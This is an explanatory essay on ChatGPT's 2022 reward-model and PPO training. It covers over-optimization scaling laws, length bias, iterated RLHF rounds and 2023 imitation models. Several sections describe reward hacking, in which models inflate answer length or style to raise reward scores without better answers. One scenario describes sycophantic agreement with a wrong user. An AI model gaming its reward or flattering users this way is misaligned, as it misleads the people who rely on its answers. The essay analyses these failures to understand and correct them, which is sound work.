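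Conversations could bring the problem back in another form. If OpenAI picked three messages from one conversation, the reward model would train on the same opening three times. Picking one message per conversation would avoid this, but OpenAI did not say how many it picked.

### Long answers and stock phrases

The best public evidence about ChatGPT's reward models is OpenAI's list of the chatbot's faults. OpenAI said the model was wordy and overused certain phrases, "such as restating that it's a language model trained by OpenAI". It attributed both faults to trainers who "prefer longer answers" and to over-optimization.

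If trainers prefer long answers, a reward model that scores long answers highly is working properly, and a better reward model would do the same. Over-optimization, by contrast, happens when the reward model is wrong about what trainers would prefer and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards that error.

The old InstructGPT demonstrations were too short to explain the length of ChatGPT's answers. The trainers' new conversations may have included longer answers, but OpenAI's word "prefer" suggests that the length came from the rankings.

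The stock phrase shows how rankings can produce a bad habit even when every trainer ranks sensibly. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to book a flight. The reply explaining that the chatbot is only a language model should rank highest. After enough rankings like this, the reward model may score the phrase highly everywhere, even in a recipe. A trainer ranking a recipe that contains the phrase may also hardly mind it, because she reads it once. A user who has read it forty times that week does mind, but the rankings don't measure repetition across conversations.

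### What over-optimization is

Much of what was known about over-optimization when ChatGPT came out is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which OpenAI cited next to the complaint about wordiness. The paper appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and set out to measure how far a model can train against a reward model before its replies get worse. Two of its three authors also worked on ChatGPT.

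Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of rankings, because someone would have to judge the replies at every stage of training. The team instead used InstructGPT's own 6-billion-parameter reward model, which it called the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, with the higher-scoring reply always marked as the preferred one. The team trained much smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model to score well with a proxy. It could check the replies' gold scores at any point in the training.

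The proxy's score kept going up. The gold score rose for a while and then fell, so past a certain point more training made the replies worse by the very standard the proxy had learned to copy. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the trained model and the model it started from (the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence), $\alpha$ governs the early gains, and $\beta$ governs how soon they become losses. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ stayed about the same for proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxies grew. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. If $\beta$ falls to 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79 when $d$ is 4.5.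 A model can therefore be trained further against a larger reward model before its gold score starts to fall, and its peak score is higher.

More rankings also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Human rankings would probably require more comparisons, because the gold model's rankings are always consistent, while InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed.

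The paper uses answer length to explain the fall. Among the replies a reward model trains on, the longer ones may really be better, since they cover more. The model can then learn that longer is better, which holds for every reply it has seen, and reinforcement learning then produces replies longer than any of those. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues report that very long answers, where short ones would have been better, were a real issue in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting. InstructGPT's drift penalty was meant to limit effects of this kind.

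So ChatGPT's wordiness doesn't set it apart from its predecessor. If anything, it is evidence that OpenAI did use the same methods, but only weak evidence, because almost any lab whose trainers liked long answers would have had the same problem.

However, the experiment leaves out half of OpenAI's explanation. The gold model was right by definition, while real labelers can favour an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Trainers who like answers that "look more comprehensive" are a good example, and a larger reward model would only have copied their preference more accurately.

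Their curve has held up reasonably well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fitted newer methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 paper as the closest earlier work, but notes that it gave no explicit law for the number of comparisons.

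The effect of the language model's size seems less settled. In the 2022 experiments, a model with 6 billion parameters peaked at about the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes training models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against reward models that reason in writing before they judge. The largest reached the highest peak but started to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for a model half its size. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because one team measured distance and the other counted steps. But they suggest that a reward model that was safe for training InstructGPT might have needed closer monitoring with a stronger starting model.

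### Length bias since 2022

Later research suggests that the preference for long answers may matter more than OpenAI's brief remark implied. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews the evidence from chat models, including a 2024 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and got most of the improvement that RLHF brings over supervised training. It also cites a correction for length that raised a reward-model benchmark score by about three points on average across 33 reward models, a modest gain.

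If the same was true of ChatGPT, part of what trainers and early users took for better answers was just greater length. Outsiders can't test this without the reward models or the rankings.

The problem persists in current systems. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), exploiting writing style, especially length, is the most common way for a model to raise its score without giving better answers. *CoLD* (2025) addresses length bias in reward models that score mathematical solutions step by step, by subtracting a penalty proportional to each step's length.

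*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. Reinforcement learning against a length-biased reward doubled the average length of answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. With a reward that took length into account, the answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Quality, at least as measured by an automatic benchmark, can therefore improve without longer answers. OpenAI seems not to have managed this in November 2022, judging by its own complaint about ChatGPT's wordiness.

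The length bias no longer always runs in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five reward models picked the correct solution to school mathematics problems when that solution was concise and when it was verbose. One of them, based on an older type of model called DeBERTa, did so 83.7% of the time for verbose solutions and 49.5% for concise ones. The other four did better with concise solutions, by about 8 to 25 points. When the researchers applied a correction meant to cancel the effect of length, the DeBERTa model's score on verbose solutions fell to 46.6%, so its earlier success had come from a preference for long text.

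### How large the reward models were

OpenAI has not published the size of ChatGPT's reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for every InstructGPT model, and anyone who gives that number for ChatGPT has taken it from there.

According to the paper, a 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict rankings slightly better, but its training was less stable. The instability mattered because the team made PPO's value function from a copy of the reward model. The value function is a second network that estimates how well a reply is going while the model is still writing it. Running two networks of that size would also have taken a great deal of computing. In early tests, reward models with 6 billion parameters trained reliably and led to equally strong InstructGPT models.

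The ChatGPT team would also have had reason to save computing power. The instability may not have carried over to newer models and better-tuned training, but the announcement doesn't address this. In any case, "same methods" can't be taken to mean that every setting was the same. InstructGPT's reward model started from a GPT-3 model that had first been trained on nine public question-answering and language datasets, which the paper says was "mostly for historical reasons".

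Many outsiders had only the InstructGPT paper to copy. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023), which presents software for training ChatGPT-like models, says that its procedure mainly replicates the one in that paper. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) pairs a large language model with smaller reward and value models, and correctly credits this idea to InstructGPT, not ChatGPT. However, only the largest InstructGPT model was bigger than its reward model, and the smallest had less than a quarter as many parameters as the reward model that scored it.

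The InstructGPT team's early tests, at least on the prompts it used, count against an intuition in Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*. This widely read introduction suggests that a reward model should need about as much capacity to understand a text as a model needs to write it.

Research since then hasn't established a best size for reward models. Below 6 billion parameters, larger ones have generally done better. Gao and colleagues found this up to 3 billion, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that models with 160 million parameters consistently beat those with 70 million. Smaller models may also rely more on simple features such as length, as the 2024 work on direct methods found.

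Above that size, larger reward models were not always better. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. The larger one did better on mathematics, science and coding, but the smaller one did clearly better on a benchmark of general helpfulness, possibly because the larger one had fitted noise in people's rankings. According to *RM-R1* (2025), some ordinary reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperform versions with 20 or 27 billion. Reward models that reason before scoring improved steadily with size up to 32 billion, but OpenAI did not describe any such models in 2022.

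Six billion parameters was therefore a reasonable size for a chatbot's reward model and would still be defensible now. The ChatGPT team had a reason to go larger, though, because two of its members had just shown that larger reward models hold up better when a model is trained against them. ChatGPT's reward model may have had six billion parameters, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

### How many there were

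OpenAI's announcement uses the phrase "these reward models", and the simplest explanation for the plural is that OpenAI trained one reward model per round. That would match the InstructGPT procedure, which trains a new reward model each time the process is repeated.

OpenAI could also have used several reward models at once. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback* did this for long answers to questions, adding up the scores of three reward models with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. A chatbot that had to be helpful and also refuse some requests might have benefited from separate scores for each. But this would have been a real change to InstructGPT's method, and it would be strange for OpenAI to indicate it only by writing "reward models" in the plural, in a section that claims the methods were the same.

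The plural may also just be loose writing, and in a passage this short it is weak evidence. In *Lecture 1*, the slides for a course on RLHF, Lambert says that OpenAI "even hinted" that the original ChatGPT used InstructGPT's three-stage recipe. "Hinted" is too weak here, because OpenAI stated outright that it had used the same methods. OpenAI did only hint at the number of reward models, and it gave no hint of their size.

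## Reinforcement learning in several rounds

A reward model only scores replies, so OpenAI still had to train the chatbot to write replies that scored higher. OpenAI wrote little about this stage beyond saying that it used PPO and "performed several iterations of this process". The full objective and most of the settings are public for InstructGPT, so outsiders have generally used the InstructGPT paper to describe this stage of ChatGPT's training.

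### The number that PPO raises

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to make this number as large as possible:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{x,y}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{RL}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,E_{x'}\left[\log \pi^{RL}_\phi(x')\right]$$

$\phi$ is the parameters of the language model in training. The reward model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, and its parameters $\theta$ stay fixed during this stage. $\pi^{RL}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes that reply, and $\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised model it started from would write it. $E$ means an average, and $x'$ is a passage of ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data.

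In the moon-landing conversation, the trainer objects that one astronaut stayed in the ship. Suppose the model replies with a 50-token correction in easy words, the reward model scores it 1.5, and the logarithm of the ratio, summed over those tokens, is 20. InstructGPT's $\beta$ was 0.02, so the penalty is 0.4 and the final reward is 1.1.

A log-ratio of 20 means that the model in training is about 485 million times as likely as the supervised model to write exactly this reply, which works out at about one and a half times as likely for each token. A reply that scored 1.8 with a log-ratio of 45 would count for only 0.9, so the penalty can outweigh a better score. The KL divergence is the log-ratio averaged over many replies. Gao and colleagues used its square root as the distance in their over-optimization curve.

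Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for $\beta$ and had people rate the resulting models. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Ratings were poor at 0, which removes the penalty, and also at 2, where the reply above would score minus 38.5 and the penalty would keep the model almost unchanged.

PPO raises the objective in small steps. The model writes replies to a batch of 512 prompts, and the reward model scores them. The value function predicts how well each reply will do, and PPO makes the tokens of a reply more likely if it did better than predicted and less likely if it did worse. To keep each step small, PPO gives no credit for moving a token's probability more than 20% from its value when the model wrote the reply. The model then writes a new batch. InstructGPT's training ran for 256,000 replies, or 500 batches, so the model answered each of the roughly 31,000 prompts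 about eight times.

### The pretraining term

The last term of the objective rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. It distinguishes PPO-ptx from plain PPO, in which $\gamma$ is 0. For PPO-ptx, Ouyang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight passages of ordinary text for every reply.

The effect shows up in academic tests. These are scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, answering without worked examples:

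| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD 2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the performance lost on translation and SQuAD 2. It did little for DROP, where most of the loss had already occurred in the supervised model. The PPO models started from a different supervised model than the SFT model in the table, trained with two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16 and with 10% ordinary text mixed in. The team also tried raising the drift penalty instead, but even a hundredfold increase did not fix the regressions.

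On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, however, the largest plain PPO model gave true answers more often than the largest PPO-ptx model, by 4 to 33 percentage points depending on the prompt. The gap was widest when the prompt included example questions and answers and told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. Adding the pretraining term also doubled the training time and barely changed labelers' overall preferences.

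The choice between plain PPO and PPO-ptx wasn't obvious for a chatbot. John Schulman's team cared about a model that could recognise its own limits, which might favour plain PPO. But the team also wanted it to help with code and general tasks, and losing a third of its score on some tests would have made it a worse assistant. Schulman said that ChatGPT's benchmark scores did not differ substantially from those of earlier models, which suggests that OpenAI had some remedy for the losses. This is weak evidence for PPO-ptx in particular, since the earlier models may have had the same losses and GPT-3.5 may have been less prone to them.

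### One conversation, one reply

Each episode in InstructGPT's training consisted of one prompt and one reply. The objective doesn't require the prompt to be a single request, so it also applies to a conversation cut off after a user's message. The conversation up to that point is the prompt $x$, and the chatbot's next message is the reply $y$.

In the moon-landing conversation, $x$ would contain the request, the chatbot's faulty first answer and the trainer's objection. The model would then write a correction and get a score for that message alone. In a separate episode, $x$ would contain only the opening request. A conversation with three user messages could therefore supply three prompts.

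The drawback is that the earlier chatbot messages in $x$ are fixed and were written by an older version of the model. The model in training therefore learns to recover from the older version's mistakes, but may later make different ones. New conversations with the current model would solve this. OpenAI may have taken the prompts for this stage from the trainers' conversations, customers' prompts in dialogue form, or both.

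### What "several iterations" means

By "iterations", OpenAI's announcement probably meant repeats of the cycle of collecting rankings, training a reward model and running PPO. Schulman used the word in much the same way when he told Patel that one source of later improvements to GPT-4 was "doing more iterations of the whole process of deploying and collecting new data". In the appendix to the InstructGPT paper, an "iteration" of PPO is one batch of 512 replies, but OpenAI can't have meant that in the announcement, because several batches would hardly have changed the model.

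In the first round, trainers talk to the supervised chatbot and rank alternative versions of some of its messages. OpenAI trains a reward model on the rankings and runs PPO against it. Suppose the trainers were nearly always right when they objected to something the chatbot said. Replies that admitted a mistake would then rank highest, the reward model would learn to give apologies high scores, and PPO would produce a chatbot that apologizes readily.

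In the second round, trainers talk to this new chatbot. One of them insists that the moon landing took place in 1959, and the chatbot apologizes and agrees. The first round's rankings included hardly any replies like that, because the supervised chatbot seldom apologized to someone who was wrong. The trainer ranks this reply last, below an alternative that politely keeps to 1969. A reward model trained on the new rankings can learn to score such replies lower, and another run of PPO can then correct the chatbot.

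More rankings of the old chatbot's replies would have worked less well, because few of those replies would have shown the new fault. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, explains more generally that a reward model learns from the early model's replies, which mostly deserve low scores, so its scores become less reliable as the replies get better. The survey describes repeated rounds as effective but expensive and slow, since people have to rank new replies every time.

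Gao and colleagues had worked out how much rounds might help. They took their curve for the true quality of replies and split the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The gain over a single round is $\beta d \log k$, where $\beta$ comes from the over-optimization curve, not the drift penalty. With the same invented values as before, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, one round peaks at 1.36, and two rounds that together cover the same distance would reach 2.30. If each round instead covered a single round's best distance, the total would double to 2.72.

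Gao and colleagues said the result could hold only up to some number of rounds. They also assumed that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round can be added together, neither of which is guaranteed. Using several rounds doesn't reduce the losses that the formula includes in $\alpha$, such as those from random error in the reward model's scores.

Collecting new rankings doesn't change what trainers like. If trainers favoured long answers in every round, each new reward model would have learned that preference, which may be why the chatbot was still wordy after several iterations. OpenAI also blamed the wordiness on over-optimization, so by its own account the rounds had not eliminated over-optimization.

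Ouyang and colleagues had already made some limited use of repeated rounds of reinforcement learning for InstructGPT. Earlier work that used them includes OpenAI's 2020 project on summarization, according to *RLHF Deciphered*. It is therefore fair to call this the same method, though OpenAI seems to have relied on it more heavily for ChatGPT.

### What the announcement leaves open

"Several" could mean three rounds or eight. The rounds may have been very unequal, with most of the rankings in one and a few hundred new ones in another. If OpenAI trained a new reward model each time, it could have kept or dropped the earlier rankings.

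It is also unknown whether OpenAI trained against the newest reward model in each round by starting from the supervised model or from the previous round's chatbot. The choice also affects which model the drift penalty keeps the new one close to. The InstructGPT paper describes using the improved reward model to train "a new policy" (a policy is the model in training), which sounds like a new start, but the wording is brief.

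*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* suggests that these details matter. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi varied how they passed comparison data from one round to the next, which reward function they used and how they initialized the model. On a benchmark with a known standard for good replies, over-optimization tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to that standard. But with some ways of initializing the model, it often failed to recover from over-optimization in an early round. The 2022 ChatGPT announcement doesn't describe any of these three choices, so a rival lab that copied its "several iterations" would have had to settle them by trial.

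### Which inferences hold up

OpenAI said in its announcement that it used PPO to train ChatGPT. Schulman, who co-wrote the PPO paper, confirmed the use of reinforcement learning to Patel in 2024 when he mentioned "RL, which we did".

Popular explanations often present the InstructGPT objective as ChatGPT's, which is a reasonable guess about its form. We can't check whether ChatGPT also used the same numerical settings, and there are reasons to doubt that it used all of them. Ouyang and colleagues chose their settings by trying several and having people rate the results. Without the pretraining term, every run with a learning rate above a certain value diverged, meaning that training broke down. For the largest model, the cost of training limited them to testing two learning rates. Settings this sensitive usually need retuning for a new starting model, longer prompts and repeated rounds,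 and Liam Fedus said that the ChatGPT team had "tuned the training process a bit". ChatGPT may well have used a $\beta$ of 0.02, but that figure comes from InstructGPT.

It is harder to tell whether PPO was what made ChatGPT good. The best evidence that it was comes from InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73.4 ± 2% of the time. Both models came from GPT-3, so the starting model can't explain the difference.

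However, the comparison doesn't show how much PPO itself contributed, because InstructGPT had also learned, through the reward model, from rankings of replies to 33,000 prompts that the supervised model never saw. Measuring PPO's contribution would require giving the same rankings to a simpler method, such as training the supervised model to imitate only the top-ranked replies. Ouyang and colleagues listed this test among their open questions, and OpenAI used a similar method, FeedME, for text-davinci-002. OpenAI's later switch to PPO for text-davinci-003 suggests that it thought PPO did better, but it published no comparison of the two on the same base model.

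### Schulman's recipe for a copy

Schulman doubted that outsiders could have copied ChatGPT with human-written data alone, but he thought they could have come "decently close" if they could have fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Without reinforcement learning, they would have wanted to do several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, with people editing the model's own replies each time. He told Patel that this "looks a bit more like RL" and would have been "non-trivial".

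On this account, PPO could be replaced, but the training had to be repeated. In both of his routes, the model writes replies, people correct or judge them, and the next model learns from that feedback. Ouyang and colleagues had also suggested having labelers edit replies, which might be a more efficient kind of feedback than rankings.

Schulman was drawing on his experience of what had worked and described no experiment. He also assumed access to the GPT-3.5 starting model, which the people who tried to copy ChatGPT in 2023 did not have.

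### The imitations of 2023

Most of these efforts started from LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had released to researchers in February 2023. A Stanford team made Alpaca by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on about 52,000 instructions and answers generated by text-davinci-003. Another academic group trained Vicuna on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Neither team used reinforcement learning, and many people found the results surprisingly close to ChatGPT.

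Alpaca and Vicuna don't show that PPO was unnecessary, because their training data came from models that OpenAI had already trained with PPO. They benefited from OpenAI's rankings without having to collect any, and showed that a much cheaper supervised procedure can copy a good deal of a finished assistant's behaviour. This is little evidence about how to make the first such assistant.

*LIMA* (2023) is a better test because it did not depend on a chatbot's answers in this way. It fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, most of them carefully chosen from what people had written online, and used no reinforcement learning. People comparing the replies tended to prefer LIMA's to those of a version of Alpaca of the same size, which had 52 times as much training data. They also preferred LIMA's to text-davinci-003's, by a smaller margin. Google's Bard did better than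 LIMA 42% of the time, and Claude and GPT-4 generally did better.

This result seems to count against Schulman's view, since LIMA's training was close to the single round on human-written data that he thought would not be enough. But LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, so the comparison can't show what reinforcement learning contributed to either. LIMA was also weaker on sensitive prompts, where a public chatbot most needs to be reliable. It responded safely to 80% of 30 such prompts, but to only six out of ten with malicious intent.

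*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) exposed a weakness in preference tests. The researchers fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of training data. Crowd workers rated the imitations as competitive with ChatGPT. In targeted tests, imitation improved the models' style and how well they followed instructions, but it did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. A confident, well-organized wrong answer can look as good as a right one to someone who doesn't check it, and the raters who preferred LIMA to text-davinci-003 could have made the same mistake.

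The team concluded that the remaining gap came mostly from the base model, and that a group with an equally capable base model could easily mimic another model's persona and behaviour without expensive annotation. This fits OpenAI's statement that InstructGPT's training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and Schulman's answer that an imitator would first have needed GPT-3.5.

PPO therefore probably helped but was not decisive. GPT-3.5 supplied most of the knowledge and coding skill, and the model learned how to use them from people's judgments of its own replies. OpenAI used PPO to train the model on those judgments, but by Schulman's account at least one other method might have come close to PPO's results. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how close, because that would require the GPT-3.5 base model and the rankings used to train ChatGPT.

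### Rounds after ChatGPT

Later models give some support to Schulman's view that repetition matters more than the algorithm. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 2, released in July 2023, over multiple rounds of RLHF. In each round, the model wrote several replies, learned from the highest-scoring ones, and then trained with PPO. Meta used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

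For Llama 3, a year later, Meta went through six rounds and dropped PPO. It used the reward model only to pick the best replies for supervised fine-tuning, then trained the model directly on preference pairs. The best models from each round supplied replies for the next. This resembles the iterated supervised training that Schulman had described two months earlier, except that a reward model, rather than human editors, selected the replies. Meta thus built a strong assistant without PPO in 2024, though it had a newer base model and far more experience than anyone had in 2022.

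The same slides label the whole recipe of 2022 and 2023 "InstructGPT" and summarize it as a single pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning. In the accompanying Interconnects podcast episode, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert says the three steps are "what constituted post-training at the time of ChatGPT coming out". He adds that the field has since moved on from almost all of the pieces. As far as is publicly known, labs now use few human demonstrations for supervised training, and reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. The large runs that became central with DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 mostly reward answers that a program can check.

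This is a useful shorthand, and OpenAI's statement about "the same methods" supports it, but it leaves out the repeated rounds. In the slides, repetition first appears with Llama 2, and Lambert groups "increased iterations" with the changes that came after InstructGPT. But OpenAI had reported several iterations for ChatGPT eight months before Llama 2's release. In this respect, ChatGPT's training was probably closer to Llama 2's than to the single pipeline, although the diagram in OpenAI's announcement shows only three steps.
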